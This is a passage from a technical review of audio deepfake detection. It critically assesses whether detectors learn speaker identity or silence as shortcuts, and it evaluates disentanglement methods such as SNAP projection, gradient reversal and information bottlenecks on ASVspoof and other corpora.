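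Dao and colleagues propose a second cause, which would operate even if every speaker occurred in both classes. A generator is trained on many voices, and its clones may resemble an average of them, a "model voice". Clones of different people would then sound more alike than the people do. A detector could learn the typical voice of each generator in its training data, but that would not help it detect clones from a new generator.

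The evidence is a t-SNE plot, which places similar embeddings close together on a flat map, of one randomly chosen speaker from each dataset. Each speaker's real clips form one group, while the spoofed clips split into several, each from a particular generator. This shows that different generators' clones differ from the target voice in different ways, but not that generators shift different people's voices towards the same voice. Testing that would require checking whether clones of many people lie closer together than those people's real recordings do.

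Another problem is that speaker embeddings reflect more than the voice. In *Explaining Speaker and Spoof Embeddings via Probing*, Liu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2024) found that embeddings from ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition network, were also good for identifying which generator had made a clip. If the network used by Dao and colleagues behaves similarly, clusters containing only spoofed clips would form even if every clone had exactly the right voice. The readers' different microphones and rooms may also affect the clusters. The clusters therefore show that speaker embeddings largely predict the label in ASVspoof 5, but not that the voice is the reason or that any detector uses this relationship.

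Dar and Ross see the same danger in ASVspoof 2019, because its genuine speech comes from people and its synthetic speech from machines. But the same 20 people appear in both classes, so knowing whose voice is in a clip does little to predict the label, which weakens their argument. Identity could help a detector only if the clones didn't match their targets' voices.

### What a detector's embeddings contain

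The most direct evidence on what detectors retain about speakers comes from Liu and colleagues, and it mostly points the other way. They used probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a trait from the embeddings of an already trained network. If the classifier works on clips it wasn't trained on, the embeddings must carry information about that trait.

Liu and colleagues probed AASIST, a detector that later served as a reference system for ASVspoof 5. Their copy was trained on the ASVspoof 2019 training set and represented each clip as 160 numbers. They compared it with ECAPA-TDNN, whose embeddings have 192 numbers, and probed both models on clips from the 2019 evaluation set. To test for speaker identity, they used only real speech, with the same people in the classifier's training and test clips. To test for other speaker traits, they used different people in the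 two sets so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising individuals.

The classifiers identified both the speaker and the speaker's gender more than 90% of the time from the speaker-recognition embeddings. With AASIST's embeddings, they identified gender moderately well and the speaker poorly. They had trouble recovering age and accent from either network's embeddings, perhaps because everyone recorded was a native English speaker aged 18 to 38.

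For traits measured on a scale, Liu and colleagues reported R², the share of a trait's variation that the predictions account for. Pitch had the highest R² for both networks, while speaking rate and clip length ranked in the middle. So AASIST seems to discard much of what distinguishes one person from another but keep some broad properties of the voice.

Information can be present in an embedding without affecting the decision. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the distributions of AASIST's scores for men and women and found no significant difference. They suggest that the detector uses its information about gender to cancel out differences between male and female voices. To support this, they measured the distance between real and spoofed speech within each gender. The distances for men and women overlapped more in the final embedding than in the output of the network's first stage.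 That fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the later layers discarded part of the gender information.

The gender result is also a weak test of shortcut learning. The generators imitated the same men and women who supplied the real speech, so gender was not useful for predicting whether a recording was real or fake. A trait that did predict this might well have changed the scores.

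Liu and colleagues also sped up and slowed down the test clips. Small changes made little difference to AASIST's error rate, but large ones raised it considerably, which they take as a sign that the detector uses speaking rate. Large speed changes probably alter pitch too, as they acknowledge, so the experiment does not show that speaking rate alone caused the effect.

The study covers one older detector and one clean corpus. Its probing test also used speakers who were absent from AASIST's training data, so it could miss the shortcut. The shortcut requires a detector to memorise its 20 training voices, and a detector could do that and still be bad at telling new voices apart.

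Detectors built on self-supervised models may retain more information about the speaker. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (Dao, Matrouf and Evans, 2026) plots the embeddings of a detector based on XLS-R for ten speakers from the ASVspoof 5 training set. The embeddings partly grouped by speaker, although the detector was not trained to recognise speakers. Retraining it to suppress identity lowered its pooled error rate across four test sets, but so did retraining it to recognise speakers better. This suggests that identity is not simply a harmful shortcut, because strengthening it should then have made the detector worse.

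### Does speaker identity dominate WavLM's features?

*SNAP* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that speaker identity dominates the features of the self-supervised model WavLM and masks the fainter traces of synthesis. It calls this speaker entanglement. A t-SNE plot in the paper shows clips clustering by speaker rather than by whether they are real.

Such plots can exaggerate or hide structure, so Jung and colleagues also calculated silhouette scores, which measure how tightly groups cluster. For each clip, let *a* be its average distance to the other clips in its own group and *b* its average distance to the clips in the nearest other group. The silhouette is

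*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

The score is close to 1 if a clip is much closer to its own group than to the other, 0 if it is equally close to both, and negative if it is closer to the other group. Jung and colleagues averaged the scores for clips of five speakers from the ASVspoof 2019 training data, using equal numbers of real and spoofed clips for each combination of speaker and generator.

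| How the clips are grouped | WavLM, last layer | After SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| By speaker | 0.026 | −0.002 |
| Real or synthetic | 0.118 | 0.181 |

In the WavLM column, the clips hardly cluster by speaker, and they cluster somewhat better, though still loosely, by whether they are real. If speaker identity dominated, the first row should have the higher score. These numbers are weak support for the claim and arguably count against it.

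WavLM's features can contain speaker information even when their silhouette score is low. WavLM is very good at speaker verification, and a classifier can often find information that is spread over hundreds of dimensions without forming visible clusters. A better test of dominance would measure how much of the variation between clips comes from differences between speakers and how much from the difference between real and synthetic speech.

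SNAP removes the directions in which speakers differ most, and a simple classifier trained on what remained had lower error rates than one trained on ordinary WavLM features. However, the change in silhouette scores does not isolate the effect of this removal, because the scores before SNAP come from WavLM's last layer, while SNAP works on the 8th and 22nd. Those two layers might separate real from synthetic speech better even with all the speaker information left in. To check this, Jung and colleagues would need to score the same two layers before the removal.

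They also report that the ordinary WavLM detector did not improve steadily as they added training speakers, and sometimes got worse, whereas the SNAP version kept improving. They attribute this to entanglement, but adding speakers should make it harder to rely on memorised voices, so it is not obvious why a detector that relied on them would get worse.

### Changing the speaker and measuring the score

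Dar and Ross tried to find out whether identity affects individual decisions. Their Identity Sensitivity Score starts from the detector's estimate that a clip *A* is fake, expressed as log-odds ℓ. For each of ten other speakers *S*ᵢ, they compute

*p*ᵢ = σ(ℓ + 5 · cos(*A*, *S*ᵢ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

The cosine measures how similar the clip's speaker embedding is to the other speaker's. The sensitivity score is the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the ten results. On ASVspoof 2019, the median score was 29 times higher for AASIST's wrong decisions than for its correct ones. For another detector, RawNet2, it was 52 times higher for wrong decisions.

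In this calculation, Dar and Ross take the speaker term from a separate network and add it afterwards, without ever running the detector on a different voice. The same addition changes *p*ᵢ a lot when the detector is undecided and hardly at all when it is confident, so the sensitivity score largely measures uncertainty, and uncertain decisions are more often wrong. When one wrong and one right decision by AASIST are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher sensitivity score 95.4% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ordinary uncertainty.

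Dar and Ross recognised this problem and ran a second experiment that did change the voice. For each detector, they chose 500 real clips that it had classified correctly, half with the highest sensitivity scores and half with the lowest. They used a voice-conversion system, FreeVC, to give each clip another speaker's voice. AASIST's estimate that the clip was fake moved by an average of 0.107 in the high-sensitivity group and 0.0056 in the low-sensitivity group, a 19-fold difference. For RawNet2, the difference was 31-fold.

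Uncertainty could also produce this gap. Suppose the conversion adds 1 to the log-odds of every clip. An estimate of 0.3 rises to 0.54, while an estimate of 0.001 rises only to 0.0027, so the first increase is about 140 times as large. Comparing the changes in log-odds would have avoided this problem.

Voice conversion also turns real speech into synthetic speech, so a detector that worked well and ignored the speaker entirely should have raised its score sharply on every converted clip. AASIST's tiny response in the low group means it still accepted nearly all of those clips, so it missed the synthesis and barely responded to the change of speaker. Dar and Ross reasonably describe their findings as "consistent with — not proof of" reliance on identity.

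Ahmadiadli, Zhang and Khan (2025), in *Beyond Identity*, likewise attribute poor results on new corpora to "implicit identity leakage", an idea from research on fake video. They created extra training examples by replacing a band of frequencies in a fake with the same band from a real recording of the same speaker. Their detector then improved on three other corpora. But they did not measure how much it relied on speaker identity before or after the change, and training on varied distortions often helps a detector for other reasons.

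### Silence, codecs and microphones

Evidence for a different shortcut, silence, is much stronger. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that real clips in ASVspoof 2019 tend to start and end with longer silences than many of the fakes. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the systems' output has little of it.

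Müller and colleagues gave a small network only the length of each clip's opening silence. The network had an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation set, where guessing gives 50%. When they cut the silence from the test clips, the EER of a more capable network trained on untrimmed audio rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. RawNet2 had an EER of 3.6% when trained on untrimmed clips and 15.5% when trained on trimmed ones.

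Some of this loss may occur because trimming removes legitimate evidence along with the accidental cue. Silence in a real recording contains faint room noise and microphone hiss, which a generator may not reproduce well. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that the amount of silence mattered most for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence mattered for detecting voice conversion.

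In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell whether a detector relies on a shortcut or just has difficulty with unfamiliar recordings. They alter a suspected cue in the test clips, leave the traces of synthesis alone, and see whether detection gets worse. In this test, they added four seconds of silence to the spoofed clips in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. The detectors all used XLS-R. Two were trained on audio with added distortions only (the RawBoost method), and two on a broader mix that included trimmed silence, noise, echo and codecs. The table gives detection costs, where 0 is perfect, calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

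| Training method and data | Original clips | Silence added at the start | Silence added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, 2019 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Broader mix, 2019 | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| RawBoost, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Broader mix, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding silence to the start of the fake clips raised the first detector's detection cost about 65-fold. The detectors take in only about four seconds of audio, so if the software kept the beginning of each padded clip, hardly any speech was left. Silence at the end avoids this problem, but the cost still rose about 45-fold. Adding silence to the real clips as well made almost no further difference, as expected if the detector associated silence with real speech.

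Rubio and colleagues conclude that the broader mix stops detectors from relying on silence as a shortcut. But those detectors did so much worse on the original clips that, among detectors trained only on 2019 data, the RawBoost version still had the lower absolute cost after the silence was added.

Adding ASVspoof 5 to the training data reduced but did not eliminate the dependence on silence. The organisers trimmed silence from the evaluation clips, but the training clips still differ in silence and loudness between genuine and fake speech, according to Rubio and colleagues. A detector trained on ASVspoof 5 can therefore learn to rely on silence as well as on speakers, and either may cause its failures on other data.

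Detectors can also use codecs and microphones as shortcuts if these correlate with the real or fake label. *Beyond Silence* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately created such correlations by adding noise or MP3 compression. Detection looked nearly perfect when the training and test data had the same correlation. When the researchers reversed it in the test data, the detectors did worse than random guessing.

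A codec that affects real and fake speech alike gives a detector no clue about which is which. On the telephone recordings of ASVspoof 2021, Rubio and colleagues found that the old mobile-phone codec GSM raised the detection cost of the first two detectors in the table by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. They interpret this as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, which hurt any detector regardless of the cues it has learned.

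### An experiment that would isolate the speaker

Testing for a speaker shortcut requires changing which voices go with which label during training while keeping everything else fixed. Dar and Ross acknowledge that a causal explanation needs an experiment at the training stage, and none of these studies ran one that changed the training data.

ASVspoof 2019 would suit the purpose, since it has real and cloned speech for all 20 training speakers. A researcher could set aside some clips of each speaker for testing, then use the rest to train one detector on only real recordings of ten speakers and only clones of the other ten. A second detector would train on as many real and cloned clips as the first, from the same generators, but with all 20 speakers in both classes. Both training sets would need equal silence at the edges of clips and the same loudness. The microphone and room would not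 need matching, because *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes a source corpus recorded entirely in one hemi-anechoic chamber.

If detectors learn to recognize speakers, the first detector should accept more clones of people whose voices were always real in its training data and reject more real recordings of people whose voices were always fake. The second detector should not show this pattern. The real recordings provide stronger evidence than the clones because they contain no traces of synthesis that could explain a rejection.

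The same experiment on ASVspoof 5 would need new recordings. Each reader in that dataset used their own equipment, so a detector that seemed to respond to a reader's voice might be responding only to the microphone. Recording some of the readers again on a different device would separate the effect of the voice from that of the microphone.

The idea of a model voice needs a different test, because it does not depend on which people are in the training set. One could measure how close each real speaker's embedding is to the average embedding of a generator's output, then check whether a detector trained on that generator wrongly rejects the closest speakers most often. The speakers would have to be new to the detector and recorded under the same conditions, with the same amount of silence.

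## Can signs of synthesis be separated from speaker identity?

Researchers have not established how much detectors rely on who is speaking, but several groups have built detectors meant to disregard it. They try to split a recording's features into a part that carries identity and a part that carries spoofing artifacts, which is called disentanglement. If this works, a detector can no longer use the speaker's identity as a shortcut, and a bank might be able to send out features that reveal little about the caller.

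Removing identity could also help a detector that hadn't relied on it. A detector trained on 20 people has to find a small difference between real and fake speech among much larger differences between people's voices. Removing those larger differences makes the small one easier to learn. A lower error rate after removal therefore doesn't prove that the detector had been relying on identity.

### Removing the directions in which speakers differ

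Projection is the simplest method. Suppose a network summarises each clip as two numbers. Changing the speaker moves a clip along the direction *s* = (1, 0), and synthesis moves it along *a* = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1. To remove the speaker, subtract from every vector its component along *s*. The artifact direction then becomes

*a* − (*a* · *s*)*s* = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

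Removing the speaker direction reduces the squared length of the synthesis direction from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. In general, the share lost is (*a* · *s*)², the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The loss is zero only if the directions are at right angles.

The harm to detection can be much smaller than 36% if speakers vary a lot along the removed direction. Suppose clips also vary for other reasons, with a variance of 0.04 along each axis. One measure of how well a linear classifier can separate two classes is the squared distance between their averages along each axis, divided by the variance along that axis and summed over the axes. If speakers do not vary at all, the total is 0.36/0.04 + 0.64/0.04 = 25, and dropping the first axis removes 9 of the 25, or 36%. If speakers add a variance of 1 to the first axis, its contribution falls to 0.36/1.04, or about 0.35,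 and dropping it lowers the total by only about 2%.

In the second case, the first axis was already almost useless, so a classifier trained on many speakers would learn to give it little weight even without projection. Projection should therefore help most when the training data has few speakers and those speakers differ strongly along a few directions.

SNAP, the method that Jung and colleagues propose, does the same thing with 2,048 numbers per clip. They average the outputs of WavLM's 8th and 22nd layers over time, join the two averages into one vector *z* and scale it to length 1. For each training speaker, they then compute a centroid, the average vector of that person's clips. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the centroids differ most. With the top five directions as the columns of a matrix *U*, the cleaned vector is

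*z̃* = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)*z*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A logistic regression with 2,049 learned numbers then classifies *z̃* as real or synthetic.

Five directions probably do not capture all the differences between speakers. The centroids of the 20 speakers in the ASVspoof 2019 training set can differ along up to 19 directions, and new speakers may differ in other ways.

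The method also needs real and synthetic speech from the same people. A speaker's centroid includes their synthetic clips, so it shifts in the artifact direction in proportion to the share of clips that are synthetic. If that share is the same for every speaker, the shifts are equal and don't affect the differences between centroids. But if all of Anna's clips are real and all of Ben's are cloned, the difference between their centroids is also the difference between real and fake speech. Projecting it out would give the two classes the same average, and a linear classifier would have almost no way to tell them apart. ASVspoof 2019 avoids this problem because all 20 speakers appear in both classes.

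### Does the projection explain SNAP's results?

On In-the-Wild, SNAP had an EER of 15.39%, compared with 22.22% for an ordinary WavLM detector. It also had a lower EER on the three ASVspoof test sets, including 5.42% compared with 8.38% on the 2021 deepfake data. But this comparison has the same weakness as the silhouette scores, because the ordinary detector used WavLM's last layer, and Jung and colleagues give no error rate for layers 8 and 22 without the projection.

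Other experiments suggest that the choice of layer matters a lot. Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, attached a small classifier to each layer of six pretrained models in turn, without adjusting the models. In every model, the error rate fell through the intermediate layers and rose towards the output. Layer 8 of WavLM Large, the model that SNAP uses, gave an EER of 6.0% on In-the-Wild with no attempt to remove speaker information. That figure is not directly comparable with SNAP's, because Serrano and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 5 and Jung and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 2019.

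Two studies that did train on ASVspoof 2019 allow a closer comparison, though with the smaller WavLM Base:

| Detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Layer | Speaker removed? | EER on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large, Pascu and colleagues | Last | No | 32.8% |
| WavLM Large, Jung and colleagues | Last | No | 22.2% |
| WavLM Large, SNAP | 8 and 22 | Yes | 15.4% |
| WavLM Base, Pascu and colleagues | Last | No | 37.6% |
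| WavLM Base, Elabid and Arar | 4 | No | 18.3% |
| WavLM Base, Elabid and Arar, silence trimmed | 4 | No | 15.1% |

*Towards generalisable and calibrated audio deepfake detection with self-supervised representations* (Pascu, Stan and colleagues, 2023) reports the last-layer results, using logistic regression as SNAP does. The layer-4 results are from *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026), which used a slightly larger classifier. For WavLM Base, moving from the last layer to the fourth roughly halved the error rate. The larger classifier may explain some of that drop, but the drop is almost three times the 6.8 points by which SNAP beat its baseline.

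The first two rows describe nearly the same detector, but their results differ by more than ten points. Pascu and colleagues trained on the development set as well, and the two groups may have prepared the data differently in other ways. Whatever the cause, such details can matter more than the effect that Jung and colleagues credit to speaker removal.

The smaller model also matched SNAP after Elabid and Arar trimmed silence from the ends of the training and test clips. Their estimate of the benefit of trimming at this layer is uncertain because In-the-Wild has only 54 speakers. When they resampled the speakers at random many times, a detector's EER on this corpus typically varied by about five points in either direction. Comparisons between two detectors on the same speakers are more precise, but small differences on In-the-Wild are still unreliable.

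Later layers are not always worse. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (Mallat and Panariello, 2026) concludes from tests on ASVspoof 5 that WavLM's deeper layers seem to encode general signs of synthesis rather than the signature of each attack. The best layer evidently depends on the data, so results from other corpora cannot show how much SNAP's two layers contributed to its improvement. Testing those layers with and without the projection would show this. Until someone does, the choice of layers could account for all of the improvement.

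Jung and colleagues ran another experiment that controls better for the speaker. They took real recordings of 32 people from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks, and used two systems, CosyVoice 2 and F5-TTS, to clone each voice saying the same words. They used half the speakers for training and half for testing, and tested whether detectors trained on one system's clones could recognise the other's.

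SNAP had an equal error rate (EER) of 10.50% in one direction and 9.25% in the other, compared with 23.75% and 29.75% for a detector built on WavLM. Every voice appeared equally often as real and as fake, so knowing the speaker did not help predict the label. The WavLM detector's errors must therefore have come from something other than a speaker shortcut, most likely from having learned the traces of one generator. If the projection helped SNAP, it probably did so by removing irrelevant variation, since there was no speaker shortcut to remove.

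The 9.25% also does not reflect how poorly SNAP performed at its default threshold, where recall was 7% and precision was 100%. If synthetic speech was the positive class, which Jung and colleagues do not specify, the detector caught only 7% of the clones and never flagged a real recording. It ranked the clips well, but its threshold did not suit the new generator.

### Training a detector to confuse a speaker classifier

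Projection removes fixed directions from a finished network's output, whereas gradient reversal changes the network during training. Dao and colleagues studied the effect of speaker identity with SInMT, a method in which an XLS-R model produces features for two classifiers, called heads. One head classifies a clip as real or fake, and the other identifies the speaker. Each head has a loss, a number that measures its errors, written as *L*ₛ for detection and *L*_d for speaker recognition.

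Training normally changes every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Both heads learn in this way, but the parameters θ of the shared XLS-R model follow

θ ← θ − η(∂*L*ₛ/∂θ − λ ∂*L*_d/∂θ),

where η is the size of the step. With λ = 1, the minus sign in the brackets makes XLS-R change so as to lower the detection loss and raise the speaker loss. The speaker head meanwhile keeps looking for any identity information that is left. With λ = −1, the sign flips and XLS-R learns to help both heads. Dao and colleagues could therefore use one design both to remove identity and to reinforce it.

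They trained on ASVspoof 5 and compared the two versions with an ordinary detector without a speaker head. For the two ASVspoof 2021 tests, they used recordings with pauses and silence removed, so detectors could not exploit them. The table gives EERs in per cent.

| Test set | Ordinary detector | Identity reinforced | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 4.31 | 3.76 | 3.58 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 4.64 | 5.29 | 4.98 |
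| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 12.14 | 8.67 | 8.41 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 8.58 | 8.41 | 7.57 |
| Average | 7.41 | 6.53 | 6.13 |

Removing speaker identity lowered the average error from 7.41% to 6.13%, but reinforcing it achieved more than two thirds of that improvement. Learning to recognise speakers as well as fakes may simply make a network less likely to overfit the training set. Almost three quarters of the gain from removal came from one test set, the logical access data.

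Training time could explain some of the remaining difference between the two versions. Dao and colleagues made the identity-removing detector by training the finished identity-reinforcing detector further with the gradient reversed. A fair comparison would give the identity-reinforcing detector the same amount of extra training without the reversal.

Removing speaker identity was also not consistently better than reinforcing it on individual attacks. On attack A11 of the logical access data, the EER fell from 17.02% to 10.30% with reinforcement and to 8.76% with removal. On A18, it fell from 19.67% to 11.18% with reinforcement, but only to 15.45% with removal.

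On ASVspoof 5 itself, both versions did worse than the ordinary detector. If the ordinary detector had benefited from a link between voices and labels, removing identity should have worsened its results on this dataset, and reinforcing identity should have improved them. Removing identity did worsen the results, but reinforcing it worsened them more. The differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point, and Dao and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so chance may partly explain them.

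Another difficulty is that gradient reversal aims for a high speaker loss, which a network can reach without discarding identity. *Speaker-invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training* (2019), on recognising emotion in speech, points out that the features may merely lead the speaker head to confuse each person with someone who sounds similar. The head then does badly, but the features still narrow down who is speaking. A separate classifier might recover the speaker, so testing for leftover identity requires more than the head used in training.

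### Using a speaker-recognition teacher

SInMT requires a speaker label for every training clip, and ASVspoof 5 has only 400 training speakers. Dao and colleagues later replaced the labels with a teacher, the same VoxCeleb2 speaker-recognition network they used to look for clusters of voices. In this version, the speaker head learns to reproduce the teacher's embedding of each clip, while the reversed gradient trains XLS-R to prevent this. The method therefore works on data without speaker labels.

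Strong reversal could also destroy artifacts that resemble features of a voice. To limit this, Dao and colleagues added a variational information bottleneck, which restricts how much information the speaker head can receive. For each clip, the bottleneck computes a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ for each of its outputs, and then draws the output at random:

*z*ⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, with εⱼ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

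A penalty makes information expensive. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the distribution of *z* and a standard normal distribution:

*L*_VIB = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

The penalty is zero if every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1. The output is then pure noise and contains nothing about the clip. To pass on information, the network must let μⱼ or σⱼ vary from clip to clip, which raises the penalty. With two outputs and spreads of 1, for example, μ = (2, 0) gives a penalty of 2, while μ = (0.2, 0) gives a penalty of only 0.02 but is hard to tell from noise. The speaker head should therefore use only the strongest signs of identity, and the reversal should remove only those.

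The whole network minimises

*L*ₛ + α*L*_d + β*L*_VIB,

with the gradient of the speaker branch reversed before it reaches XLS-R. Here *L*_d is the squared difference between the speaker head's output and the teacher's embedding. Dao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1.

They trained on ASVspoof 5 and tested on nine other corpora in English. Their results make it possible to compare the bottleneck and speaker removal separately, in EER per cent:

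| Test set | Ordinary detector | Bottleneck only | Speaker removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 4.30 | 3.95 | 2.37 | 2.31 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 9.48 | 7.24 | 6.61 | 5.18 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 11.55 | 9.41 | 7.15 | 6.12 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 4.83 | 5.49 | 4.15 | 3.71 |
| Fake-or-Real | 11.52 | 6.14 | 5.16 | 5.38 |
| CodecFake | 30.33 | 24.69 | 24.00 | 22.07 |
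| DFADD | 2.11 | 2.80 | 1.72 | 4.13 |
| LibriSeVoc | 7.82 | 2.99 | 5.26 | 2.62 |
| SONAR | 24.37 | 9.37 | 21.32 | 23.17 |
| All clips pooled | 13.67 | 11.83 | 11.37 | 10.15 |

The pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all clips, fell from 13.67% to 10.15%. SInMT, which used 400 speakers, reached only 12.83% on the same test, so the teacher's exposure to more voices may have helped. But a bottleneck without speaker removal lowered the pooled EER to 11.83%, about half of the full improvement.

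Pooling gives more weight to the larger corpora. The unweighted average of the nine EERs is 11.8% for the ordinary detector, 8.0% for the bottleneck alone, 8.6% for speaker removal alone and 8.3% for the full method, which combines the two. The bottleneck alone did slightly better than the rest because of SONAR, where it scored 9.37% and the full method scored 23.17%. Without SONAR, the full method would average 6.4%, ahead of the bottleneck alone at 7.8%.

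This large difference probably comes from the bottleneck's position. The version without speaker removal has no speaker head, so the bottleneck must restrict what the detection head receives. In the full method, the bottleneck restricts the speaker head, and the detection head gets uncompressed features. The two columns therefore reflect different uses of a bottleneck, and the "both" column does not show the effect of combining speaker removal with a bottleneck on the detection head. That combination seems worth trying, given the result on SONAR.

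The full method was also somewhat less accurate on ASVspoof 5, the corpus it was trained on. Its EER there was 5.19%, compared with 4.64% for the ordinary detector in the SInMT experiments, which has the same design and training data.

### What does speaker removal actually remove?

Speaker embeddings can also reveal which generator made a clip, so training XLS-R to hide the teacher's embedding may remove signs of particular generators along with identity. This could account for some of the improvement, because a detector that ignores signs specific to its training generators should work better on new ones.

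In *Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection via Information Bottleneck Enhanced Adversarial Alignment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) again used XLS-R, gradient reversal and a bottleneck, this time to remove generator-specific traces. They replaced the speaker head with one that tries to identify which attack produced a fake. They point out that the artifacts that distinguish attacks also reveal that a clip is fake, so crude removal can destroy the evidence. To reduce this risk, they also gave the attack head the detector's current confidence that the clip was fake.

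Across five tests, the detector with both the reversal and a bottleneck on the detection side had an average EER of 3.95%, compared with about 7.1% for an ordinary detector with neither. The bottleneck alone lowered the average to 5.56%. The reversal alone raised it to 13.92%, nearly double the ordinary detector's rate, so the reversal helped only when combined with the bottleneck.

These results show the same kind of improvement as the teacher method, but they do not involve speaker identity. To test whether identity or traces of the generator explain the teacher method's benefit, one could give the speaker head a target that contains identity but no trace of the generator. This target could be the teacher's average embedding of the target speaker's real recordings, used for both real clips and clones of that person. If the benefit remained, identity would be the more likely cause.

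### Keeping identity in a branch of its own

A network can put speaker identity in a separate embedding rather than remove it. *Dual-Granularity Orthogonal Disentanglement for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that splits into two branches after a few shared layers, each producing an embedding of 256 numbers. One embedding, *z*_c, is used to classify the clip as real or fake. The other, *z*ₛ, is used to identify the speaker and is trained only on real clips, so that synthesis artifacts do not affect how it represents a voice.

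Two penalties keep the embeddings apart. The first is the average size of the cosine between them,

*L*_cos = average of |cos(*z*_c, *z*ₛ)|,

which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles for every clip. The second uses a batch of clips to compute the covariance *C*ᵢⱼ between the *i*th number of one embedding and the *j*th number of the other:

*L*_cov = (1/256²) Σᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ².

The network minimises the detection loss plus 0.1 times the speaker loss plus β times the sum of the two penalties. The weight β rises smoothly from zero to 0.5 during training so that the branches can first learn their tasks.

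Two embeddings can be at right angles and still contain the same information. Suppose the identity embedding is (*p*, *q*) and the other embedding is (−*q*, *p*). Their dot product is −*pq* + *pq* = 0, so they satisfy the first penalty, but either one can be calculated from the other. The covariance penalty would detect this overlap because *p* appears in both embeddings, but it detects only linear relationships. If *p* is distributed symmetrically around zero, its covariance with *p*² is zero, even though *p* completely determines *p*².

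The average cosine fell from 0.342 without the penalties to 0.048 with them. Two unrelated random vectors of 256 numbers have an average cosine of about 0.05, so the first penalty was as effective as it could be. A more flexible classifier might still be able to identify the speaker from *z*_c.

On In-the-Wild, a single-branch network had an EER of 25.86%. Adding an identity branch, without separating the two branches, lowered it to 23.48%. The cosine penalty lowered it to 22.16%, and both penalties together to 21.58%. More than half of the improvement came before any separation. Similarly, most of SInMT's improvement appeared even when identity was reinforced. Training a detector on speaker identity seems to help whether or not the network then excludes that information from its decisions.

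Gradient reversal did slightly worse than no separation (24.18% against 23.48%), but slightly better on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data (8.91% against 9.05%). The simplest interpretation is that reversal made little difference in this network. Dao and colleagues had more success with it, but they started from a large pretrained model, whereas Liu, Lv and colleagues trained 2.1 million parameters from scratch.

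The small network's results are also much worse than the best available. Liu, Lv and colleagues call it comparable to much larger pretrained models because their own WavLM detector had an EER of 21.85% on In-the-Wild. Serrano and colleagues got 6.0% with a single layer of WavLM Large, though they used different training data. Nobody has yet tested whether the two penalties would still help a detector built on such a model.

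Liu, Lv and colleagues also leave it unclear which data they trained the network on. They mention a training set for ASVspoof 2021, but that edition had no new training data. The 22,296 spoofed clips they list match the number in the ASVspoof 2019 development set. This uncertainty matters mainly for their results on ASVspoof 2021, where training and test material might overlap.

### Mixing real and fake speech from the same person

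The fifth method needs no speaker classifier. Ahmadiadli and colleagues first trained a network to tell ordinary fakes from fakes they had altered using real speech by the same person. They tried swapping frequency bands, inserting short stretches of the real speech, and adding it quietly as background noise. Both kinds of clip have the same target voice, so speaker identity does little to help the network tell them apart. They then trained the network to tell real speech from fake, starting from what it had learned in the first stage.

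The best manipulation differed between corpora. Swapping the 2,000–3,500 Hz band lowered the EER on In-the-Wild from 37.7% to 26.4%. Swapping a random band lowered it from 43.0% to 27.0% on ADD 2022, whose recordings contain noise and music. On Fake-or-Real, the random swap raised the EER from 49.3% to 59.2%, which is worse than guessing, although the F1 score at the fixed threshold rose slightly. Only F1 therefore improved on all three corpora.

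Ahmadiadli and colleagues also adjusted the network's last layer on training data from each of these corpora before testing. Their results show how well the features adapt to a new corpus, which is easier than detecting fakes from a source the detector has never encountered.

### Why separation needs labels and assumptions

All of these methods rely on labels that either identify the speaker or mark speech as real or fake. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a method without labels or built-in assumptions cannot reliably separate the factors behind its data.

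Their theorem states that, for statistically independent factors *z*₁, …, *z*_d, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, even though every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z*. A model that uses these mixed factors can then explain the data as well as one that uses the original factors.

A rotation gives a simple example. Let *v* stand for the voice and *a* for the strength of the artifacts, and suppose that both follow independent standard normal distributions. Now define

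*m* = (*v* + *a*)/√2 and *n* = (*v* − *a*)/√2.

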